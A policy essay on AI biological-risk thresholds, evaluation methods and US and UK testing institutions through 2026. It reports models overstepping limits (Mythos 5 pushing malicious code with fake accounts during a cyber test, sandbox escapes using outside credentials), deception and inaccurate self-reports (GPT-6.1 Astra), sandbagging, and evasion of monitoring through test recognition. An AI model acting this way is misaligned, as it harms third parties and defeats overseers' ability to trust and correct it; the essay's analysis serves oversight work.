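In 2026 Anthropic based its judgements on two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. *Section 2*, an online summary of the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed CB-1. The model had also reached the top of many of the concrete tests, which makes them less useful for judging how dangerous the next model is. By then the company had revised its policy to rely less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk. According to *CB Threat Models*, a companion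 summary, Anthropic put the model below CB-2 because the model favoured over-complicated plans and could not reliably tell workable ideas from unworkable ones.

*Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's system card for the later Fable 5 and Mythos 5, again put the underlying model below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so it released the model in two forms. Fable was for general use and blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos had fewer restrictions. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites biomedical researchers to apply for access to the current version of Mythos through a verification programme.

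In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed the model above CB-1 and below CB-2. The model shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1, another recent model, below CB-2. Anthropic gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable.

The company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2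 but wanted to know what score would have counted as crossing it. He was not convinced that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

The threshold also changed during the year. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 had referred to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, a model had to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it seems to set a higher standard. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that the case for placing that model below CB-2 rested mostly on its performance in red-teaming. The latest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Anthropic's decision about the highest level of risk therefore depended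 largely on expert opinion, and the company both chose the standard and applied it.

In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent because the model had been stopping too much harmless work, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Virology and toxicology remained off limits. A month later, the company said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). The case suggests that concern about skilled users is reasonable, though it does not show how much Claude had helped them.

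### Did the evidence justify regulation?

Opponents of regulation could cite the two studies of January 2024. About a week after RAND's results appeared, the policy writer Dean Ball used them in *AI Biorisk*, published in Hyperdimensional. He complained that prominent papers on the danger cited one another's unsupported claims, and that Anthropic would not publish the research behind Amodei's testimony to the Senate. He doubted that a model trained on internet text could add much to what was already online.

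That April the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, went further in *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, which claimed that experts had made an "about-face". In 2023 they had warned that chatbots could make bioterrorism easy, but when they studied the question, a few months later, they found little or no added risk. ITIF concluded that the early proposals would have stifled innovation without making anyone safer from biological weapons.

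Ball was right about the state of the evidence. OpenAI itself wrote in January 2024 that RAND's study was the only one to have compared the help a model gives with that of existing resources. Amodei had asked Congress for mandatory testing six months earlier, before any public trial could support the request.

However, ITIF read too much into the results. Two small studies had failed to find a significant difference, which is much weaker than finding that no difference exists. ITIF's main example of overreach was a ban on open-source language models, a drastic step that would need strong evidence. A duty to test models and report the results, like the one in the 2023 executive order, needs much less evidence because its purpose is to find out whether the danger is real.

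The usual defence of acting early is that capabilities were rising, so a reassuring result would soon be out of date. Mouton and colleagues recommended continued monitoring for this reason, and Anthropic said that protecting Opus 4 early let it refine the safeguards before it needed them. Later events mostly support this defence. In 2023 several of RAND's teams gave up on their model and went back to Google, but by late 2026 most participants in Anthropic's exercise said they could not have finished without theirs. The two exercises were too different to compare directly, but it is clear enough that models were becoming more useful for this work.

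This evidence has two weaknesses. Most of it comes from Anthropic, which has long favoured regulation. It is also strongest for skilled teams, while many of the warnings in 2023 were about people with no scientific training. For novices, the best published evidence is still the laboratory trial, which found a modest and uncertain benefit. Precaution was reasonable given the trend, but the claim that chatbots would soon let almost anyone make a weapon went well beyond the evidence at the time. No published trial has since confirmed it.

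It also matters how easily a safeguard can be reversed. Anthropic reserved the right to relax the protections on Opus 4 if further tests showed that it did not need them, and it loosened Fable's blocks once their drawbacks became clear. A legislature could not have corrected a detailed statute so quickly. Weak evidence is therefore a better basis for a duty to test than for fixed rules about what a model may answer.

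Ball made another objection that no trial could resolve. He argued that software spreads easily and attackers will not obey rules about it, so governments should concentrate on the physical steps in making a weapon. They could require DNA suppliers to screen orders, control exports of synthesis machines, and make data centres and automated laboratories verify their customers. Like other biodefence, these measures would give governments little they could reuse to address loss of control of AI. Governments can also regulate AI developers, and they cannot use DNA screening to detect when a new model has become more dangerous.

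### Agreement on methods but not on a pass mark

By late 2026 there was a fairly standard way to test a model for biological risk. Anthropic had used expert red-teaming, trials with people and automated questions for Mythos Preview, much as it had for Opus 4 a year earlier. But there was still no agreed result at which a model became too dangerous. OpenAI had no such figure in 2024, Hong and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was no consensus on what counted as meaningful uplift for novices, and Mowshowitz was still asking in November where the cutoff lay. The tests could narrow the uncertainty but seldom gave a decisive answer.

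With an agreed procedure for these tests, a government can require developers to run them, publish their methods and let outsiders check the work, even if experts disagree about what the results mean. A law that requires safeguards above a certain score is much harder to write, because someone has to choose the score. Anthropic avoided choosing one by acting when it could not rule out the danger, but that left the company to decide how much doubt justified acting. A regulator applying the same rule would need enough expertise of its own to challenge the company's judgment.

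## Whether tests built for biology can detect misalignment

The argument for starting with biology assumes that governments can reuse testing systems built for biology to test for loss of control. Much of what those systems include can also be used to measure what a model is able to do. It works less well for detecting misalignment, which concerns what a model tends to do, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

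### Capability and propensity

A capability evaluation is meant to find the model's best performance. Testers give the model tools, try many prompts and switch off its safeguards. They count a success even if it comes on the tenth attempt, because one success proves that the model can do the task. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, but that evidence gets stronger the harder the testers have tried.

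A propensity evaluation measures how a model ordinarily behaves. Testers might leave a password where the model will find it, without permission to use it, and count how often the model uses it anyway. One such use shows that the behaviour happens, but even a hundred runs without one show only that it is fairly rare in situations like those tested. If testers pressure the model into misbehaving, they learn mostly about the effect of the pressure. The result also depends on the model's instructions, its tools and what is at stake, so the test has to resemble real use.

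For some years developers could rely on capability tests alone, because a model that cannot hack, copy its own weights or do AI research can do little damage by itself, whatever its tendencies. That argument weakens as models improve, and by 2026 it no longer held for hacking.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) learned about a model's propensities from a test of its capabilities. AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of the 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake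 accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that the attempt caused no real-world harm. The test revealed this behaviour because the model could reach people who were not part of the exercise.

### What carries over

Outside testers need roughly the same access to study dangerous autonomous capabilities as they do to study biology. METR (2026) assessed how well Mythos 5.2 could do AI research by sending it tasks through Anthropic's API. Anthropic also answered a questionnaire and gave an interview. METR relied heavily on one task, based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on work with checkable results, but probably could not fully automate AI research.

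Access of this kind is too shallow for assessing misalignment. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the company's argument was coherent but could not independently check its facts. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect better terms in future because Anthropic has announced new arrangements for independent evaluators.

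Secure facilities for biological testing are only partly suited to testing autonomous abilities. Their security mainly protects information, with testers keeping hazardous questions and answers where few people can read them. A test of autonomous abilities must also confine the model. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its July incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design before resuming. It now requires test environments to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

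That rule is sensible, but it can weaken propensity tests. AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. The more tightly testers seal an environment, the less it resembles the real world and the easier it may be for a model to recognise as a test. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI companies moved quickly on containment after the summer's incidents, while the ability to detect loss of control fell behind.

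Elicitation, the skill of getting a model's best work out of it, transfers easily from virology to hacking or AI research. A good tester knows how to break a task into steps, which tools to supply and when a clumsy prompt has caused a failure. The same habits can spoil a propensity test. If the prompt steers the model towards a bad action, the result is weak evidence of what the model would have done without the steering. Elicitation is still useful for finding the rare situations in which a model misbehaves, as long as nobody treats the result as a measure of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

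Thresholds tied to safeguards work where testers can describe a capability and someone knows how to respond to it. Besides its biological thresholds, Anthropic has a marker for AI research, which is a sustained doubling of the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. People argue about this marker much as they do about the biological thresholds. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automating research. Mowshowitz objected because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

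No developer has a similar marker for misalignment. A company could pledge not to release a model that deceives users in more than, say, one in 10,000 tasks, but it would need a trustworthy way to measure the rate. It would also need a safeguard to apply when a model failed. Retraining might not work, because it might only teach the model to behave well in tests. Anthropic instead gives an overall judgement of the risk of catastrophic harm, such as "low" or "very low".

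The published report is the easiest part to copy. Anthropic's reports on misalignment have a threat model, evidence, limitations and sometimes an outside review, much like its reports on biology. A reader can compare a virology score with human experts' scores, but has to accept a long argument to be convinced by a misalignment report. Mowshowitz considers this difference smaller than it looks, because he thinks Anthropic's judgements about every risk category are ultimately "a function of vibes". Publication also creates a specific risk for propensity tests, because a detailed description may end up in later models' training data and help them recognise the test.

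Expert staff may be the most valuable thing to reuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 frontier systems, and the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes both close work with defence science agencies and a research programme called the Alignment Project. After the July incident, AISI carried out its own alignment investigation and published it within three months. But Britain set up the institute in 2023 with a broad remit for AI safety and security, and an agency that had hired only weapons specialists would have been less ready for such an investigation.

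### A worked example

The following hypothetical numbers illustrate how reassuring a perfect record on a propensity test is.

If testers run a model in 1,000 independent situations where it could do something seriously wrong, and it never does, they can say with 95 percent confidence that its true rate of bad actions is no higher than about 0.3 percent. If the rate were *p*, the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.003. Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

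Now suppose the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, and that it always behaves well when it suspects one. Only the other 40 runs are evidence of how it acts the rest of the time, and 40 clean runs give an upper bound of about 7 percent, about 24 times the earlier 0.3 percent. To get back to 0.3 percent, the testers would need 1,000 clean runs without suspicion, which at this rate means 25,000 runs in total.

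The gap matters because companies use these systems at large scale. If 30,000 agents each faced one comparable choice, the lower of the two bounds would allow for up to about 90 bad actions, and the higher for nearly 2,200.

The assumption that suspicion always leads to good behaviour is deliberately harsh. If suspicion made no difference, all 1,000 runs would count. The effect on a given model is probably between these extremes, and testers can find it only by measuring how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour. But even 7 percent may be too optimistic, because the 40 runs might be unusually simple ones with little at stake, or the model might have suspected a test without showing it. The calculation also treats the runs as independent, and 1,000 slight variations on one scenario provide much less evidence than 1,000 different scenarios.

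In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, all the participants knew they were in a study. If that knowledge made them work harder, it probably did so in both groups, so comparing the groups largely removes the effect. A propensity test has no second group to cancel out the effect of observation. Recruiting more people would also have made up for the trial's small number of successes, but adding more runs to a propensity test does not help if the model recognises nearly all of them as tests.

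Randomly assigning people to groups in an uplift trial would not correct for a model that deliberately gave poor advice. Only one group uses the model, so its poor advice would make the benefit look small however many people took part.

### Why biological testers need alignment research

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. It directly threatens biological testing because the most useful result is often a low score, which is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could.

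Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below its higher biological threshold partly because the model's plans had flaws. A model that was hiding its ability might produce similarly flawed plans. Limited ability is a simpler explanation than concealment, but expert graders cannot distinguish the two by reading the plans alone.

A model can sandbag without a hostile aim. If it has learned to avoid helping with weapons, it might answer vaguely out of caution instead of openly refusing. Testers can reduce this problem by using a "helpful-only" version of the model. This would help less if the model had learned that appearing weak leads to fewer restrictions. Testers could then compare its performance on biological tasks and on harmless tasks that need the same skills, or briefly retrain it to see whether its score rises suspiciously fast. They could also look for signs of concealment in its internal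 activity. All of these methods come from research on alignment and related fields.

Anthropic appears to have put some of them into practice. According to jc-aiwiki's *claude mythos preview*, the company kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview away from its internal coding agents for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments, including checks for sandbagging on tests of dangerous capabilities. An online wiki is a weak source for the details, but the arrangement makes sense because if a model might be holding back, an alignment check has to come before anyone relies on its biology score.

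So the two fields depend on each other more than the argument for starting with biology suggests. Biological testers can pass on facilities and skills to misalignment researchers, but they also need those researchers' help to know whether their own results are sound. An agency authorised only to assess weapons capabilities could justify hiring people to study deception and test recognition, because its weapons assessments would be unreliable without this work. The work would not by itself allow the agency to act when a model was misaligned but had no dangerous knowledge of biology.

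### What testers found in late 2026

Test recognition is now common in the most capable models. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This rate matches the illustrative 960 runs in 1,000, but the finding is much weaker than the example's assumption, because it does not show that the model acted differently after considering that it might be in a test. A careful person might also wonder whether an odd situation was a test and carry on as usual.

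The same work was part of a wider study of monitoring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to catch a model's bad behaviour are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. This matters for test recognition because testers often learn that a model suspects it is being tested from its written reasoning. If models come to rely less on written reasoning, a fall in visible suspicion could mean either that models suspect tests less often or that testers can no longer see when they do.

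Anthropic has tried to measure suspicion from a model's internal activity. An investigator uses interpretability tools, which translate this activity into something readable, to review transcripts from an automated audit. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that internal signs of suspicion were connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. These figures appear in a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

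The 43 percent figure is in one way more worrying than AISI's 96 percent, because it concerns choices as well as thoughts. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect. Suspicion might lead a model to behave better, behave worse, or just mention the suspicion to the user. Without that information, nobody can work out how much to discount a clean record.

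Anthropic's sandbox results show why the discount matters. In November 2026 the company tested models in a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened so that a model could leave if it tried. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic said made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

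XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic agree Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The explanation could be better training or greater awareness of tests. Between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, suspicion that affected a choice rose from 36 to 43 percent, while the rate of leaving the sandbox barely moved. If suspicion were keeping the models inside, one might expect a larger drop. This evidence is weak because the two measurements come from different tests and the figures cheema compares do not include Mythos 5, where the change of interest began.

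A model's suspicion that it is in a test can also make its behaviour worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July test in simulation to find out why the model had attacked real people. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

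Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count a model's bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. This is good advice, since a model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation can do real damage. A model that recognises a test may look safer than it is because it behaves well for the testers, or it may act more recklessly because it believes that nobody can get hurt. Since the effect can go in either direction, testers cannot correct for it by adding a standard margin of error.

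### How developers' policies came to cover misalignment

Developers' first safety policies focused on capabilities. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for stronger protections if a model substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomous abilities. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from that December, tracked CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomy. Neither policy set a limit on how often a model could deceive people or exceed its instructions.

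Misalignment first entered company safety frameworks as a condition attached to an autonomy threshold. Under Anthropic's revised policy of October 2024, if a model could do the work of a junior researcher at the company, Anthropic would have to make a positive case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. In February 2025, Google DeepMind added to its framework an approach to deceptive alignment, in which a system deliberately undermines human control. In April 2025, OpenAI listed sandbagging and undermining safeguards as areas for research, while it had thresholds for better-understood dangers.

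By 2026 Anthropic was publishing separate assessments of misalignment. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, examined whether Mythos Preview might take autonomous actions that later contributed to serious harm. The routes it considered included the model copying itself out of the company and operating alone, and a rogue copy continuing to run inside the company. Both could happen before any customer had access to the model.

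Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists misalignment first among its threats from autonomous AI. It assesses misalignment through a chain of claims, rather than by comparing a score with a threshold as a biological assessment does. Anthropic argues that known misalignment would probably cause little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it has not noticed is very unlikely. To support the second claim, it cites experience with earlier models, adversarially designed training processes, how it trained the current models, and its alignment test results. It then argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably contain most of the harm if it were wrong.

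Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from pervasive misalignment it had failed to notice. Its safety argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is absent, and that claim depends partly on tests the model may recognise. Anthropic lists this among its report's limitations and acknowledges that the model may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

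At about the same time, in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to low from very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

Biology played a limited role in this history, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies covered autonomy as well as weapons from the start, in 2023. Attention to misalignment grew mainly out of the autonomy thresholds, and incidents in cyber tests then led Anthropic to change its rating. Biology did help establish the practice of tying a test result to a particular safeguard, which Anthropic first used in earnest for weapons. Anthropic has mostly been unable to use this practice in its misalignment assessments.

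### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI provided the clearest case of a company basing a release decision on misalignment. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI had called the model state of the art in fields including software engineering, cybersecurity and science, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back.

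*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Both measure how a model tends to behave. None of the reasons OpenAI gave concerned helping someone make a weapon, and a biological test would not have revealed the problem.

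A developer without an agreed limit on deception can decide whether to release a model by comparing it with the previous one. This is practical, but the previous model may already have been too deceptive, and the new one might score better only because it is quicker to recognise the tests. A bad result is easier to trust, since a model that was hiding its deception would presumably have done better. Alignment tests are therefore stronger grounds for stopping a release than for approving one.

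Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not make it. To make such decisions, a government would need the authority to block a release, access to the results of the company's alignment tests, and staff who could tell whether the model had recognised that it was being tested. It would also have to consider what happened to the model afterwards. Jain said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as for its users, but cancelling the launch did not in itself stop the company from running the model internally.

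## Washington: from biological reporting thresholds to testing of models

To overrule a company about a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, American officials would need to see its test results before release. For about a year they had a legal right to such results under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report to the federal government, and it set a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data. The order and what followed it are a good test of whether concern about biology wins bipartisan support for lasting institutions.

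### The executive order of 2023

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Its reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later adopted. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

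The lower threshold covered specialised biological design tools, which take much less computing power to train than a general chatbot. The largest of these was Evo 2, released in February 2025, which took 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. That is about 22 times the biological threshold but only about one forty-fourth of the general threshold.

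The special reporting threshold for biological models gave biology clearer priority than any other federal rule did, but it did little to prepare anyone for loss of control over AI. A model that predicts DNA sequences does not browse the internet or run code, so learning to test one would teach officials little about whether an AI agent follows its instructions.

The general reporting duty was more useful for that purpose, and it began well before a model's release. Companies had to report to the government their current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights, how the companies protected those weights, and how the model did in red-team tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results on four subjects: help with biological weapons, finding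 and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could replicate itself or spread. Concern about bioterrorism alone would not have been a reason to ask about self-replication.

The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" was similarly broad. It covered large general models that could pose a serious risk to security, with examples including CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. In an annotated version of the order from CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explained that this was because retraining can remove a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars.

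The order included loss of control from the start, but most of its specific assignments concerned weapons. One subsection dealt with CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". The Department of Homeland Security had to report on which kinds of model posed CBRN risks and recommend how to oversee them. The Pentagon had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, and the White House science office had to set up a framework for screening orders for synthetic DNA. The Energy Department's new testing tools had to cover nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats. No agency received a comparable assignment on models evading human control, perhaps because it was less clear what to ask for.

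Biology's political appeal may well explain the order's weapons assignments, since Rocco Casagrande's test tubes had made an impression on security officials earlier that year. It does not explain the clause on human control, an idea that was already circulating. Anthropic's first safety policy, published a month before the order, covered autonomous abilities as well as misuse.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. The order had lasted less than 15 months. Its biological provisions did not prevent this, but the revocation is an imperfect test of biology's appeal because the order also dealt with civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy, which gave its opponents many other reasons to dislike it. The order was also easier to undo than a statute,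 because a president can revoke an order without a vote of Congress.

### The Romney framework

A narrower proposal from Congress is a better test. On 16 April 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King sent the leaders of the Senate's AI working group a plan for federal oversight of frontier AI. *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (King, 2024) called it the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with extreme risks from advanced models. The plan left out the parts of Biden's order that were unrelated to catastrophic risk.

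In the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, according to the copy in AGORA, senators proposed oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models to reduce biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. They were therefore willing to regulate models while companies were still building them, even though they had only weapons and cyberattacks in mind and left out loss of control.

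The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) welcomed the senators' proposal but said it should also cover the difficulty of controlling increasingly capable autonomous systems. MIRI was asking at the outset for an extension that advocates of starting with biology expect to come later.

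The framework never became law, so it is unknown whether its scope would have expanded. It shows that concern about weapons could bring four senators from both parties together on an ambitious plan, but it did not create an institution, and Congress had not passed anything similar by December 2026. Its failure is weak evidence against the political appeal of biological risk, because most bills fail whatever they are about, but it cannot count as a success for the argument either.

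### The testing body that survived

A small office inside NIST was the institution that lasted. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 it announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release.

The institute's early guidance was already narrower than the executive order. The order had named the evasion of human control as a risk, but the draft on dual-use models that NIST published in July 2024 dealt with misuse, and its examples were weapons, cyberattacks and help for malicious people. This happened under Biden, so the change of administration cannot explain all of the narrowing.

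On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the institute's core mission would continue and credited support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public, as MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

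CAISI stayed at NIST, kept using voluntary agreements and continued to evaluate models for national security risks. It also gained tasks that suited the new administration better. The list that the Commerce Department published at the time, reproduced by the science-policy organisation SSTI, included assessing foreign AI systems and the state of international competition. Another task is to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

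Biological risk probably helped CAISI survive, since Lutnick's department named it as one of three risks to test for, along with cybersecurity and chemical weapons. But CAISI also assesses Chinese models, helps industry write standards and has no power to compel anyone, which makes it easy for either party to support. Nobody has separated the effect of biology from the effect of these other features.

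In May 2026 CAISI extended its agreements to three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow government staff to evaluate models before and after release and carry out related research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies could take part, and some of the work could happen in classified settings.

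CAISI had also renegotiated the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements outlasted the executive order, but the government could change their terms without a vote, and a developer could refuse to sign. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original two had no provision for making the results public.

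A lasting institution also needs money and a legal basis. IFP, a Washington think tank, put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimated that it needed at least $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan. A bipartisan measure to establish CAISI in law has existed for some time, and a large House draft included it in June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Without such a law, a future Commerce Secretary could reorganise CAISI as easily as Lutnick did.

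### Does CAISI test for loss of control?

By October 2026 the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though its old abbreviation is still more familiar. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), so the new name does not imply a new focus on systems smarter than people.

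CAISI's description of its work does not list loss of control. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the office will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Apart from the new name for AI, this wording had not changed since June 2025, despite a year and a half of advances in AI and the incidents of summer 2026.

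The phrase "such as" allows for other risks, and more risks now count as "demonstrable". After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it became much harder for a sceptical official to call loss of control hypothetical. CAISI could probably start testing for loss of control under its existing mandate, without waiting for Congress.

Some of CAISI's work is close to alignment research. One of its tasks is to look for backdoors and other "covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of America's adversaries. Finding a hidden behaviour takes similar skills whether a foreign government planted it or it emerged by accident during training. CAISI's research blog has also covered cheating on tests of AI agents, which is a concern in alignment research too. However, the backdoor work is about foreign sabotage, and the work on cheating is partly about making test scores accurate.

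CAISI has dealt with loss of control most directly in advice to companies. In October 2026, it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromise the limits or oversight their operator has imposed. This definition describes bounded loss of control without using that term, and it applies inside the developer, before any release.

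The timing suggests that the July attack made this work more urgent but did not start it. NIST had already held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May, with more than 400 participants, as a result of the 2025 AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the workshop report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The October practices, by their own account, draw on existing cybersecurity guidance, so the government was applying older methods to loss of control, but from cybersecurity rather than biology.

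CAISI returned to misuse in its next major document, draft advice about measuring uplift, on which it asked for comments in November 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) may make uplift studies easier to compare, but such studies do not test for misalignment.

In its publications, CAISI advises companies about loss of control but does not list it among the things it tests for. Most of its evaluations are not public, so it may have tested for loss of control without announcing it. Even so, its mandate contains no commitment to do such testing.

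### The British comparison

Dropping "safety" from an institute's name does not have to narrow its work. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before Washington renamed its own, and continued to fund alignment research. Its staff also investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked real targets and measured how much harder models were becoming to monitor.

The American and British offices have similar origins and have often worked together. NIST lists a joint pre-release test of a model, done when both were still safety institutes, and another joint project in 2026. Both offices study cyber and biological misuse, but Britain gave its institute a broad remit in 2023 and kept alignment in that remit when it renamed the institute. The American office also started under an order that mentioned human control, but its guidance concentrated on misuse, and its 2025 mandate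 named only weapons and cyber risks.

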